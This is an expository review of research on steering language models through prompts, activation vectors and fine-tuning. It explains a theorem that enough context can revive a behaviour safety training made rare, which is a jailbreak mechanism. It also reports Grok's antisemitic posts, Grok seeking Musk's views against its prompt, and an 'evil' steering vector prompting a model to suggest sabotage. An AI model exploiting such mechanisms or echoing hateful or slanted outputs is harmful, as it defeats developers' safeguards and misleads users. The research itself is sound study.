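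The wording of a claim also affects how often models follow it. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) phrased false claims such as "London is the capital of France" in 19 ways and tested them on open models with 1 to 30 billion weights. The models followed a claim more often than average when it was phrased as a command to remember something, an appeal to authority or a remark addressed to a child. They followed it less often when it was phrased as a question, a guess or a report of what somebody's brother believes. Much of this is sensible, because a brother's belief is weaker evidence than an encyclopedia, but the effect of talking to the model as if to a child is harder to justify.

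Du and colleagues also found that models fine-tuned to follow instructions were mostly less likely than their base versions to accept a false claim. The clearest exception was Qwen3-8B, whose fine-tuned version accepted such claims 18 points more often. Larger Llama and Gemma models also accepted fewer of them than smaller ones. Among small open models, then, larger size and further training often make a model more likely to stick to learned facts when the prompt contradicts them.

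### Compliance with interference

Counting a model's answers can miss a conflict that is still present in its probabilities. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) looked for this conflict with a version of the Stroop test, in which people are slower to name a word's ink colour when the word names a different colour. The prompts gave a familiar word a temporary meaning. For example, a glossary might define "doctor" as "forest", and the prompt would then ask for a word related to "doctor", using only the glossary. The right answer is "forest", while the familiar association is "hospital".

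The score for a prompt $x$ is the log odds of the right answer $t$ against the familiar one $d$:

$$S(x) = \log P(t\mid x) - \log P(d\mid x).$$

A control prompt replaces "doctor" with a word that has weak associations, such as "class", and leaves everything else the same. Interference is the score on the control prompt minus the score on the original prompt.

For Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, the score was 8.03 nats with "doctor" and averaged 16.64 with the neutral words. This means "forest" was about 3,000 times as probable as "hospital" after the redefinition, but would have been about 17 million times as probable if the old meaning had not interfered. A test that checks only which of the two answers is more probable would give both prompts a perfect score.

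This explains how near-total compliance and persistent interference can both be true. Interference shrinks the right answer's lead, but the model still complies as long as that answer stays ahead. Wang tested 11 open models with 1 to 9 billion weights and found average interference of between 1.31 and 2.71 nats in each. A loss of 2.7 nats makes no visible difference to a lead of 16 nats, but it turns a lead of 2 nats into a deficit of 0.7, which lowers the probability of the right answer from 88 to 33 per cent. The old meaning should therefore show up in the output mainly where the context is weak or ambiguous, or where the association is unusually strong.

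Redefinitions such as "doctor means forest" produced the most interference, averaging 3.97 nats, while redefining a word as its opposite produced the least, at 1.16 nats. Except for antonyms, interference increased with the model's usual preference for the familiar answer, as expected if learned associations cause the interference.

The growth was surprisingly slow, though. If a definition added a fixed amount of evidence to the ordinary odds, each extra nat of ordinary preference for "hospital" should reduce the preference for "forest" after the definition by about one nat. In Wang's main regression, the reduction was about 0.11 nats. A definition seems to suppress most of the old association but not all of it, which is closer to the behaviour of a model that has learned how glossaries work in general. The exact figures can't be assumed to hold for current frontier models, since Wang's models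 were small and the test compared the probabilities of two given answers instead of letting the models write freely.

### Side effects of a requested style

Most instructions ask a model to change how it writes, and have no single right answer. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) measured how well models rewrite a text on request, for example to make it harder to read and slightly longer. They used fixed formulas to score each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, so each text is a point in a four-dimensional space. The steering error is the distance $\lVert \hat z - z^*\rVert$ between the model's result $\hat z$ and the requested result $z^*$.

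This error has two parts. Miscalibration is the overshoot or undershoot along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change. Orthogonality, which measures side effects, is the part of the model's movement perpendicular to the requested direction, divided by the whole movement.

Suppose a user wants a text 0.4 harder to read and no more formal, and the model makes it 0.3 harder and 0.3 more formal. The steering error is 0.32, since the result is 0.1 too low in difficulty and 0.3 too high in formality. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. Orthogonality is 0.3/0.42, or 0.71, because the model changed formality as much as difficulty.

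Chang and colleagues found results close to that example. On 2,048 requests to change three of the four attributes, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights had a median orthogonality of 0.718, the best of any model when each gave a single answer. Its median steering error was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing results at random. Larger models were better at making changes of the right size, but hardly better at avoiding unrequested changes.

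When asked to make a text harder to read without changing its formality, Llama tended to make it more formal as well. Its steering error was 0.404 when a request moved difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when it moved them in opposite directions. Difficult prose is usually formal, so Llama seems to have learned this correlation from its training text, as with the surplus of "thee" and "thou" in imitations of period prose. Chang and colleagues did not measure the correlation in the training text, so this explanation is likely but unproven.

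Better prompts helped only with the size of the change. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, removing the instruction to change nothing else and adding specific advice on how to edit cut median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but side effects remained severe. Generating several rewrites and keeping the one with the lowest error worked better. With four attempts, the small Llama reached a median error of 0.404, compared with 0.429 for GPT-4.1 with one attempt. So the model can produce rewrites with fewer side effects, but it is unlikely to do so on any given attempt. Searching for them is slow, because each doubling of the number of attempts lowered the median error by at most 0.031.

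Chang and colleagues also trained the small model by reinforcement learning on a simpler version of the task, with only difficulty and formality. Average steering error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, well below the 0.210 that the model had reached with 128 attempts before this training. Average orthogonality rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. The paper reports that training almost eliminated the gap in side effects between requests that follow the usual correlation and requests that oppose it, but this was mostly because side effects on the first kind rose from 0.216 to 0.322, while those on the second barely fell, from 0.330 to 0.317. Part of the rise may have come from the model no longer copying out the original text, which it had done in 13 per cent of cases before training and which avoids side effects by changing nothing.

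The models in this study were not the newest when it appeared, and stronger ones may do better. Still, it describes a plausible way for training text to limit prompting. A prompt can change the output greatly in the way requested, but also introduce other traits that usually accompany the requested one in human writing.

### Grok in 2025

Something similar may have happened in public with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to users on the social network X. xAI shapes Grok's behaviour partly through a system prompt, standing instructions that come before every conversation. In February 2025, an xAI employee changed this prompt so that Grok would ignore sources describing Musk or Donald Trump as spreading misinformation. The Decoder reported that xAI confirmed the change but called it unauthorised. In May, Grok briefly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies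 to unrelated posts, including a video of a cat drinking water. According to *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*, the official explanation was again that someone had modified the system prompt.

The best-known episode came in early July. An earlier prompt had warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. Fortune (2025) reported that a new version told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect views as long as it could substantiate them. Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI connected this change with a rightward tilt in Grok's answers, and pointed out that a new system prompt can alter behaviour quickly without a full update of the model. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler, as Czopek (2025) recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

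The replies stopped that evening, and Musk wrote on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI attributed the behaviour to a code update late on 7 July. According to The Decoder, xAI said the update had restored outdated instructions, which led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, even extremist ones. xAI replaced these instructions with new ones telling Grok not to simply echo consensus views, to trust its own "knowledge and values" and to assume bias both in the media and on X.

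If xAI's account is right, the instructions made Grok take its tone from the conversation, and some of the conversations were hateful. The reported instructions did not ask for antisemitism, but people who announce that they are about to be politically incorrect sometimes go on to write it. On the mixture view, the phrase is therefore evidence that antisemitic text may follow. The episode can't confirm this explanation, which would require running the same posts through the same model with and without the phrase.

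By contrast, Grok 4, released that month, did something that no instruction had asked for. On controversial questions, it searched for Musk's opinions before answering, although its system prompt told it to look for sources representing all sides. The Decoder reported that the software developer Simon Willison thought the most likely explanation was that the model "knows" that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI. If he is right, facts the model had learned changed its behavior despite the prompt. xAI later said it had stopped the searches.

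Musk seems to have thought that instructions were not enough. On 20 June, before the July incident, he wrote that xAI would use its next model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retrain on the result. His reason, quoted in *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok* (Ngo, 2025), was that there is "far too much garbage" in any model trained on uncorrected data. Such a huge project would be worthwhile only if a model's views follow its training text closely. The plan is evidence that Musk believed this about Grok, but it is little evidence of whether such retraining would work.

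### Whether context can always bring back rare behaviour

Developers usually want to prevent outputs like Grok's by making them rare. Wolf and colleagues prove a theorem about when this fails. They assume a score $B$ that rates every sentence from −1, very bad, to +1, very good, on some behaviour such as politeness. The behaviour of a model after a prompt $s$ is the average score of its next sentence:

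$$B_P(s) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P(\cdot\mid s)}[B(x)].$$

They then group the sources in the mixture into an ill-behaved component and a well-behaved one:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the prior of the ill-behaved component, and safety training can make it very small. The theorem needs two further assumptions:

1. The ill-behaved component stays bad. After any prompt whatsoever, its average score is at most some negative number $\gamma$.
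2. It stays recognisable. However much text it has already produced, the KL divergence of its next sentence from that of the well-behaved component is on average more than some fixed $\beta > 0$.

Under these assumptions, as long as $\alpha$ is above zero, some prompt brings the whole model's average score arbitrarily close to $\gamma$, or below it. A behaviour that training made rare but did not remove can therefore come back in some context. By the same arithmetic as for the period letters, context can supply evidence for the ill-behaved component at a steady rate, and enough of it will outweigh a low prior probability for that component, however small, unless the prior is zero.

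The theorem guarantees that a finite length of context is enough. This length grows with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$, so making a behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only a fixed amount to it. Some common safeguards also only add to this length. A standing prompt that encourages good behaviour adds an amount roughly proportional to its own length, and picking the best of $n$ outputs adds an amount proportional to the logarithm of $n$.

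Wolf and colleagues also conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier for context to select. They measured a $\beta$ about five times larger for a safety-trained Llama 2 than for its base model, and suggest that training may have made the bad behaviour easier to distinguish from the rest.

How far the theorem applies to real models depends on the mixture assumption. Any distribution can be split into two components, but requiring one of them to stay bad after every prompt is a strong assumption. For example, a model might have a 1 per cent chance of making each sentence rude, whatever came before. Rudeness then has a positive probability, but no prompt can raise it above 1 per cent. The theorem doesn't apply to this model, because the probability of $n$ rude sentences in a row is only $0.01^n$. If the model contained a permanently rude component with a fixed weight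 $\alpha$, that probability could never fall below $\alpha$.

The paper's abstract extends the conclusion to any behaviour with a finite probability, "within the limits of this framework". That qualification matters a lot, because the conclusion depends on whether bad behaviour comes from something persistent that context can select, such as a persona (a character with stable traits), or from scattered mistakes. Real models are clearly not like the random one, since their outputs depend heavily on context. In experiments on Llama 2, the model's behaviour deteriorated roughly as the theory predicts. But Wolf and colleagues had to use a separately fine-tuned model as a stand-in for the ill-behaved component, because there is no natural way to extract a true one. The results support the mechanism in a model from 2023, but they don't establish that every current model has such a component for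 every unwanted behaviour.

The second assumption can fail too. Suppose the first sentence of context carries one nat of evidence, the second carries half a nat, the third a quarter, and so on. The total never exceeds two nats, so the odds never improve by a factor of more than 7.4, however long the context is. Wolf and colleagues show that a weaker version of their result holds if the evidence fades slowly enough, but it can't hold when the evidence fades this fast.

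Limiting the length of the context gives weaker protection than it might seem. Every model has a maximum context, and a developer can set a lower one. But at one nat of evidence per sentence, a prior of one in a billion reaches even odds after only about 21 sentences, and a prior of $10^{-100}$ after about 230. A short limit would help against a behaviour with an extremely small prior, but it would also rule out long documents and conversations.

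Breaking the first assumption looks more promising. If training teaches a model to recover after bad text, so that its next sentence is usually good even when the previous twenty were not, then the ill-behaved component doesn't stay bad and the guarantee no longer holds. The model wouldn't need to forget what rude text looks like, and could still quote or recognise it when asked.

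## Steering by editing internal activations

A prompt can change a model's activations only through the text the model reads. Anyone who runs the model on their own computers can also change the activations directly while it writes. The simplest way is to add a steering vector.

### Building and applying the vector

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives a worked example for Llama 2-7B-Chat, an open model whose activations at each layer are a list of 4,096 numbers per token. The trait is a preference for immediate rewards. One question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. Braun makes two copies of the question, one ending with the letter of the impatient answer and the other with the letter of the patient one. The model reads both copies, and the software records the activations at layer 13 for that last letter. Subtracting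 the second recording from the first cancels most of what the copies have in common, such as the topic. Averaging the differences over 250 questions gives the steering vector:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}\right)$$

Here $a_i^{+}$ is the recording with the trait and $a_i^{-}$ the one without it. While the model writes, the software replaces the activations $h$ at the same layer with

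$$h' = h + \lambda v.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes away from the trait.

The effect on words is easiest to follow at the end of the network. There the model gives each word $w$ a score, its logit, by multiplying the activations by a fixed list of weights $u_w$ and adding up the results. It then converts the logits $z_w = u_w\cdot h$ to probabilities:

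$$P(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{k} e^{z_k}}.$$

Adding $\lambda v$ at this point raises the logit of $w$ by $\lambda\,u_w\cdot v$. If this increase is 2 for "soup" and 0 for every other word, the odds of "soup" against each alternative grow by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4. In the earlier example of "he ordered a cup of", "soup" would rise from 10 per cent to 45, while "coffee" would fall from 70 to 43 and "tea" from 20 to 12. Doubling $\lambda$ makes the increase 4 and takes "soup" to 86 per cent. "Coffee" stays 3.5 times as probable as "tea" because their logits don't change.

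This arithmetic is exact only for a vector added just before the final scores. Llama 2 has 32 layers, so a vector added at layer 13 still passes through many nonlinear layers. The same vector can therefore have different effects in different texts.

This method matters to the argument for a permanent limit because the vector comes from the model's own activations. The vector can isolate a trait only if the model already responds differently to texts with and without that trait. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, and removing the vector restores the original behaviour. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) calls this kind of control "local and reversible". Steering pushes what the model learned without replacing it, much as step 3 of the argument claims.

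Some newer methods train the vector on example texts, which could bring in information from outside the model. But the vector can't hold much, since its 4,096 numbers take up 8 kilobytes at 16 bits each, compared with about 14 gigabytes for the model's weights.

### Pushes in the wrong direction

Early demonstrations reported average effects, which hid a lot of variation. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, built vectors from 40 multiple-choice datasets, mostly about a model's personality and opinions, for Llama 2 and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. On each test question, they applied the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the logit of the answer that shows the trait minus the logit of the other answer. This difference should rise with strength if steering works, but in several datasets it fell for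 almost half of the questions.

Part of the variation came from the answer labels. Tan and colleagues had randomised whether "A" or "B" marked the answer with the trait, but some vectors still worked better when that answer was labelled "A" and others when it was labelled "B". These vectors presumably encode something about the question format as well as the trait.

Steering vectors also transferred best to a new prompt when the model's unsteered behaviour was similar under the original and new prompts. This is a problem for a method used mainly to produce behaviour the model does not normally show.

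Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, ran a similar test on 36 datasets with Llama 2, using 250 questions to build each vector and 500 to evaluate it. About a third of the test questions moved the wrong way. The share ranged from 3 per cent in some datasets to 50 per cent in others, where steering did no better than chance at moving questions the right way. A move in the wrong direction need not change the answer, because the difference can shrink and still be positive.

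They also compared seven ways of eliciting the trait during recording, such as adding instructions or worked examples. The resulting vectors steered about equally well, even though they often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). Referring to a single direction for a trait is therefore misleading.

Two geometric properties of the recordings predicted which datasets would work. One is how closely the individual differences align with their average, which is the steering vector. If 250 differences of equal length all point the same way, each has a cosine similarity of 1 with the steering vector. If they are all at right angles to one another, the similarity is only 0.06 and the steering vector is 6 per cent as long as any of them, so it represents almost nothing that the pairs have in common.

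The other property is how cleanly the recordings with and without the trait separate along the steering direction. Braun measures this by projecting all of them onto that line and dividing the gap between the two means by the typical spread:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_{+}-\mu_{-}|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_{+}^2+\sigma_{-}^2)}}.$$

Higher agreement and a higher $d'$ were each correlated with larger effects and fewer questions where steering shifted the answer in the wrong direction. Braun concludes that a single constant shift is too simple for many traits, because the model represents them in a more complicated way. If so, what the model learned determines how well this method can steer it. However, the evidence consists of correlations in one model from 2023, all based on multiple-choice questions.

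Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, seem to contradict this. Across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, they found no relationship between the size of the gap between positive and negative examples and how strongly the steered model showed the behaviour (a correlation of −0.045). But both results could be right, because Bas and Novak did not divide this gap by the spread, so a large, inconsistent gap counted as a good one.

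Other ways of editing activations have similar problems. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. Two of the methods are meant to replace worked examples in a prompt. For example, a model given several pairs such as "hot, cold" will usually produce more antonyms. A task vector consists of the activations recorded at one layer after such a prompt. Researchers substitute it for the activations on a prompt without examples. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens. Researchers add it to the activations.

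Da Silva and colleagues tested vectors on 11 tasks, including antonyms, capitals and translation, and counted how often a vector recovered at least 90 per cent of the accuracy that the model reached with five examples. Task vectors did so for 35 per cent of the combinations of model and task. Function vectors did so for 20 per cent with default settings, and for 52 per cent after a search for the best settings in each case. These figures all use the best layer for each combination, so they are on the high side.

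The remaining method, DoLa, favours tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one, on the theory that factual knowledge emerges in the later layers. It raised the original Llama's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness from 26 to 32 per cent. Of the nine other models, one improved, five stayed the same and three got worse.

Tan and colleagues found that the same datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer in both of their models, which suggested that steerability depends mostly on the trait. The larger survey casts doubt on this, at least for other kinds of edits, because an edit that works well in one model may do nothing in another.

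### Dispositions and knowledge

Bas and Novak's main result is that steering works better for some behaviours than others. They compared steering a model with a prompt that told the same model who to be, and had GPT-4.1 score how strongly each answer showed the target behaviour, from 0 to 100. Steering scored slightly higher than prompting for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) and for misaligned behaviours such as sycophancy and deception (71.3 against 69.4), but much lower for public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1).

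Bas and Novak conclude that steering changes dispositions but can't supply facts. The model had the facts, since a one-line prompt brought them out. A prompt that names Marie Curie lets the model retrieve her field, century and manner separately as each becomes relevant, whereas the vector adds the same numbers at every word. On this evidence, a steering vector draws out less of what a model learned than a prompt does. However, Bas and Novak tried only layer 15, and another layer might have worked better for people such as Curie.

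*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) found similar unevenness among 36 writing-style traits in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Bullet points, step-by-step structure, rhetorical questions and formal or informal tone were among the easiest to induce in both models. Rhyme, screenplays and conditional sentences were among the hardest. The easy traits are mostly ones that assistants already show and that affect a whole text in the same way. Rhyme matters only at the ends of lines, so adding the same vector throughout the text is poorly suited to producing it.

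Subbiah and colleagues built each steering vector from answers to short general questions, such as how to improve one's public speaking, and then used it to steer summaries and emails. Many traits became much weaker, especially in summaries. Writing in the second person and organising text under headers transferred badly in both models, but the style of a tweet came through more strongly than it had in the answers. The researchers changed the judge and the scoring scale along with the task, so some of the difference may come from the measurement.

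### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

The most useful comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), tested 23 methods on the same 500 target concepts in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights. The concepts came from a list of features found inside Gemma's activations, which should if anything favour methods that edit activations. For each concept, another model wrote 72 pairs of answers, each pair answering the same instruction with and without the concept. GPT-4o-mini then scored the steered answers from 0 to 2 on how clearly they expressed the concept, how relevant they were to the instruction and how fluent they were.

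The table shows the change in each score for the smaller model, on English instructions.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Fine-tuning all weights (13 concepts only) | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Learned direction at every layer, variable strength (A-PSR) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
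| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The difference-of-averages method from the start of this section had about a third of the prompt's effect and lost more than twice as much relevance. The best learned method had a stronger effect than prompting or fine-tuning, but its answers strayed much further from the instruction than the prompted ones. Some straying is probably unavoidable when an answer has to bring in an unrelated concept, but not all of it can be, because another learned method lost 0.59 points of relevance while its effect grew by only 0.78.

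Yang and colleagues also averaged eleven side effects, including losses in knowledge, mathematics and truthfulness. No method that edits activations had a stronger effect than the prompt without larger side effects on either model. *AxBench* (2025), an earlier benchmark with the same kind of targets, produced a similar ranking. Prompting slightly outperformed fine-tuning and far outperformed nearly all the activation methods. The one exception, a learned direction, was competitive on the smaller Gemma but far behind on the larger one, where prompting worked much better than it had on the smaller. Prompting may well gain more from scale than activation methods do, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

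In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) offer an explanation for the gap. They treat a prompt as an edit to the activations and examine what it does at each token. Popular steering methods imitate this edit poorly, but they imitate it better when the steering strength varies from token to token. A-PSR, a method from this paper, keeps a fixed direction but estimates the strength from the activations. For personas, methods of this type compared favourably with prompting. Prompting still did better on more complex instructions, which a single direction can't represent.

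### Activations that no prompt produces

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering a model almost always produces activations that no text prompt could have produced. Steering therefore differs in kind from prompting in at least one respect, though so far it has looked like a cruder form of prompting.

A model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum context length, so there are only finitely many possible prompts. At a given layer and token, each prompt produces one set of activations, which is a point in a continuous space with thousands of dimensions. A random shift from one of these points has zero probability of landing exactly on another.

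A real steering vector isn't random, because it depends on the same weights as the activations it shifts. So the proof needs another step. For a steered prompt $s$ and a candidate prompt $s'$, Mishra and colleagues define a function of the weights $\Theta$:

$$g(\Theta) = \left\lVert a_{s'}(\Theta) - \big(a_s(\Theta) + v(\Theta)\big)\right\rVert^2.$$

$g$ is zero exactly when the candidate reproduces the steered activations. Mishra and colleagues assume that the network is built from functions that equal their Taylor series near every point, as common choices do. Then $g$ is also such a function, so it is zero either for all weights or only on a set of weights with no volume. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which $g$ isn't zero, so the set has no volume, and weights drawn at random give a match with probability zero. Since there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the probability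 that any pair matches is also zero.

The theorem also assumes that the weights start from a random draw and that training consists of finitely many steps of gradient descent, which earlier work found to preserve the relevant property. The vector must average at least two texts on each side. The arithmetic must be exact, whereas real computers round numbers. Mishra and colleagues saw the same pattern in one model with heavily rounded weights, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

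Even if someone chooses a vector to match a particular prompt at one token, another theorem shows that the activations almost surely diverge at the next token. According to *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), a vector matches a prompt within an attention layer exactly when its contribution equals the update under the prompt minus what the layer would have contributed without the vector. Both sides of this equation depend on the current activations, so a vector that satisfies it for one set of activations generally won't for another.

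Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts in three small models with about 0.5 to 1 billion weights. They used an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position, and it recovered ordinary prompts exactly. They then added a vector for an "evil" persona, which made one model suggest sabotage to a user who wanted to get ahead at work. With the vector added, the algorithm failed at the first token for every prompt. When it instead chose the nearest token at each position, it mostly reconstructed the user's original question, which produced the usual harmless advice.

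This search covered only prompts of the same length as the original, so it could not have found a longer one that first describes an evil character, which is the obvious way to get similar answers by prompting. The experiment shows that the steered activations were some distance from those of the tested prompts, but it doesn't rule out that another prompt could produce activations close to the steered ones.

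The theorem leaves that question open too, because it concerns only whether activations are exactly equal. It applies even to a vector scaled down to a billionth of its usual strength, which would have no noticeable effect on the text. So even if no prompt can exactly reproduce the steered activations, a prompt may well produce the same words through different ones.

The theorem refutes a strict reading of step 3 in the argument about training text, which says that steering "only selects among learned states". If a state is a pattern of activations that some text produces, this is false for steering vectors, although prompts do select among such states on the mixture view. A steering vector creates a new combination by adding the average activations over some texts to the current activations and subtracting the average over others. Each of these components comes from text that the model has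 read, so the theorem is compatible with the loosest meaning of "tied".

### Strength and fluency

Weakly steered models still write well, so moving activations outside the set that text can produce can't be harmful in itself. Braun notes that in earlier work with Llama 2, steering strengths of 1 and −1 lowered scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, by only a couple of percentage points. How far the activations move matters more, because the later layers learned to process activations that text produces, and a large shift gives them inputs unlike any in their training.

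The formula suggests why the text then becomes incoherent. Suppose the activations have length 10 and the vector has length 1, at a right angle to them. The sum points 6 degrees away from the original direction at strength 1, 45 degrees away at strength 10, and 79 degrees away at strength 50. As the strength increases, the next word depends less on the text so far, which tends to make the model repeat itself.

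Bas and Novak observed this decline at steering strengths from 1 to 20. As strength increased, coherence and relevance fell steadily toward zero. Expression of the trait rose at first and then fell, presumably because a judge can't detect much of a trait in incoherent text. Steered answers averaged 49 for coherence across their trials, compared with about 88 for prompted ones. Vectors built from more examples could be used at higher strengths, probably because averaging removes more of the noise.

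Developers therefore have to search for a strength that makes the trait visible but keeps the text readable. Subbiah and colleagues searched over layers and strengths for settings with an average coherence of at least 75 out of 100, but some traits were still barely visible or came with incoherent text. When they combined two vectors, expression of each trait fell by an average of 16 to 40 points, depending on the model and the method of combination. Applying each vector at its own best layer preserved the traits in Qwen better than most alternatives, but coherence fell to 40. Averaging vectors of equal length at layer 16 kept coherence at 97, but trait expression fell by 40 points.

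Most methods produced no visible trait when they combined four vectors. Part of this failure comes from averaging, which dilutes each vector. The average of four equal-length vectors at right angles pushes only a quarter as hard towards each trait as one vector alone would. A higher overall strength could compensate, as Subbiah and colleagues suggest, but developers would have to find the right strength again for every combination.

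A strength that is safe in one setting may also be too high in another. Yang and colleagues applied vectors built from English text, at the same strength, to instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. With the difference-of-averages method, the gain in the concept stayed at 0.31, but the loss of fluency more than doubled, from 0.26 to 0.58. With prompting, the loss of fluency stayed below 0.02.

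## What fine-tuning changes inside a model

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, whereas a steering vector leaves them alone. Since the weights hold everything the model learned, enough fine-tuning could in principle replace all of it. In practice, developers fine-tune on a tiny fraction of the amount of text used in pretraining, and many researchers think this preserves what the model learned but changes how its outputs present it.

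### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that post-training teaches it which formats to use with users. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis, using "alignment" to mean post-training in general. If the hypothesis is right, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

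"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" reports fine-tuning a base model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 examples, three quarters of them from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit. Crowd workers then compared its answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants. They judged its answer as good as GPT-4's or better in 43 per cent of cases, and tended to prefer its answers to those of a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Although none of the 1,000 examples was a conversation with several turns, the model could hold one.

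The models in that comparison are long out of date, and the method of comparison turned out to matter more than the 43 per cent result. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the same 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. On new GSM8K questions, the first copy got 14.7 per cent right and the second 46.5 per cent. But when GPT-4o compared their answers, it preferred the first copy's 84 per cent of the time and the second's less than 1 per cent of the time. Evidently, a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples can sound like a good assistant and still be bad at the task.

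Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the number of examples. Across several model families and tasks, performance $P$ grew with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law:

$$P \propto D^{1/b}.$$

If $1/b$ were 0.1, for example, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.26. Accuracy was still growing this way after thousands of examples, though the growth must eventually stop because accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent. Formatting mistakes mostly disappeared within the first hundred examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling.

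Fine-tuning can add facts too. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after Llama 3's training cutoff, such as Miley Cyrus having the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. They asked questions that combined a new fact with an old one, such as who the father of the singer of that year's most streamed song is. Models first fine-tuned on multi-step questions learned and used the new facts better than the base model did. So step 4 of the argument for a permanent limit is false for individual facts. This is unsurprising, because fine-tuning on text lowers the same kind of loss as pretraining. However, the hypothesis is qualified by "almost entirely", and a hundred facts are very few compared with what a model learns from trillions of tokens.

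### The length of the shortest program

Part of this disagreement is about words, because neither "knowledge" nor "superficial" had a precise meaning. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues supplied one in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They define a task $T$ by its possible inputs and outputs, a probability distribution $p$ over the inputs, and a function $S$ that scores each answer. The complexity of the task at a target score $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches this score on average:

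$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \big\{\operatorname{len}(P) : \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[S(x, P(x))] \ge \delta\big\}.$$

For school mathematics at 90 per cent accuracy, this program would presumably be enormous, since it has to understand English as well as do the sums. The conditional complexity $C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the same score when it can also use a model's weights $\theta$, which don't count towards its length. The difference is the information that the model contains about the task:

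$$I(T_\delta;\theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta\mid\theta).$$

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, many tasks go from high to low complexity when a program can use a pretrained model.

No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, but the length of any program that works is an upper bound on the shortest length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built three kinds of program. Some contain a prompt, some contain examples on which the program trains the model before using it, and some contain the trained numbers of a small adapter. Python and its libraries don't count toward a program's length, so the prompt, examples or adapter make up most of it. The programs store text that has been compressed using the model itself. A passage with a probability of $2^{-300}$ under the model takes up about 300 bits, so examples to which the model already assigns a high probability take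 up less space.

They tried this with three base models, SmolLM3 with 3 billion weights and two versions of Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion, on GSM8K mathematics problems, English-to-French translation and following precise instructions. Without help, the base models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of the GSM8K problems. A 545-byte program brought the larger Olmo to 72.2 per cent. A 499-byte program raised the smaller Olmo's translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

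Higher scores require much longer programs. The largest Olmo reached 78.4 per cent on GSM8K with a program of about 151 kilobytes, so the last six points took almost 280 times as many bits as all the earlier gains. Even longer programs hardly improved the score. Raghavendra and colleagues also observed fast early gains followed by slow later ones, and the definition covers both because it includes the target score.

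In these models, post-training did most of what a long program would otherwise have had to do. With randomly initialised weights, no program got the 7-billion-weight Olmo above 1.1 per cent on GSM8K. After pretraining, its best score was 67.6 per cent, but reaching it took a program of about 625 kilobytes. The best score on instruction-following took about 3 megabytes, and SmolLM3 needed 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best score in mathematics. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 1.25 kilobytes made hardly any difference.

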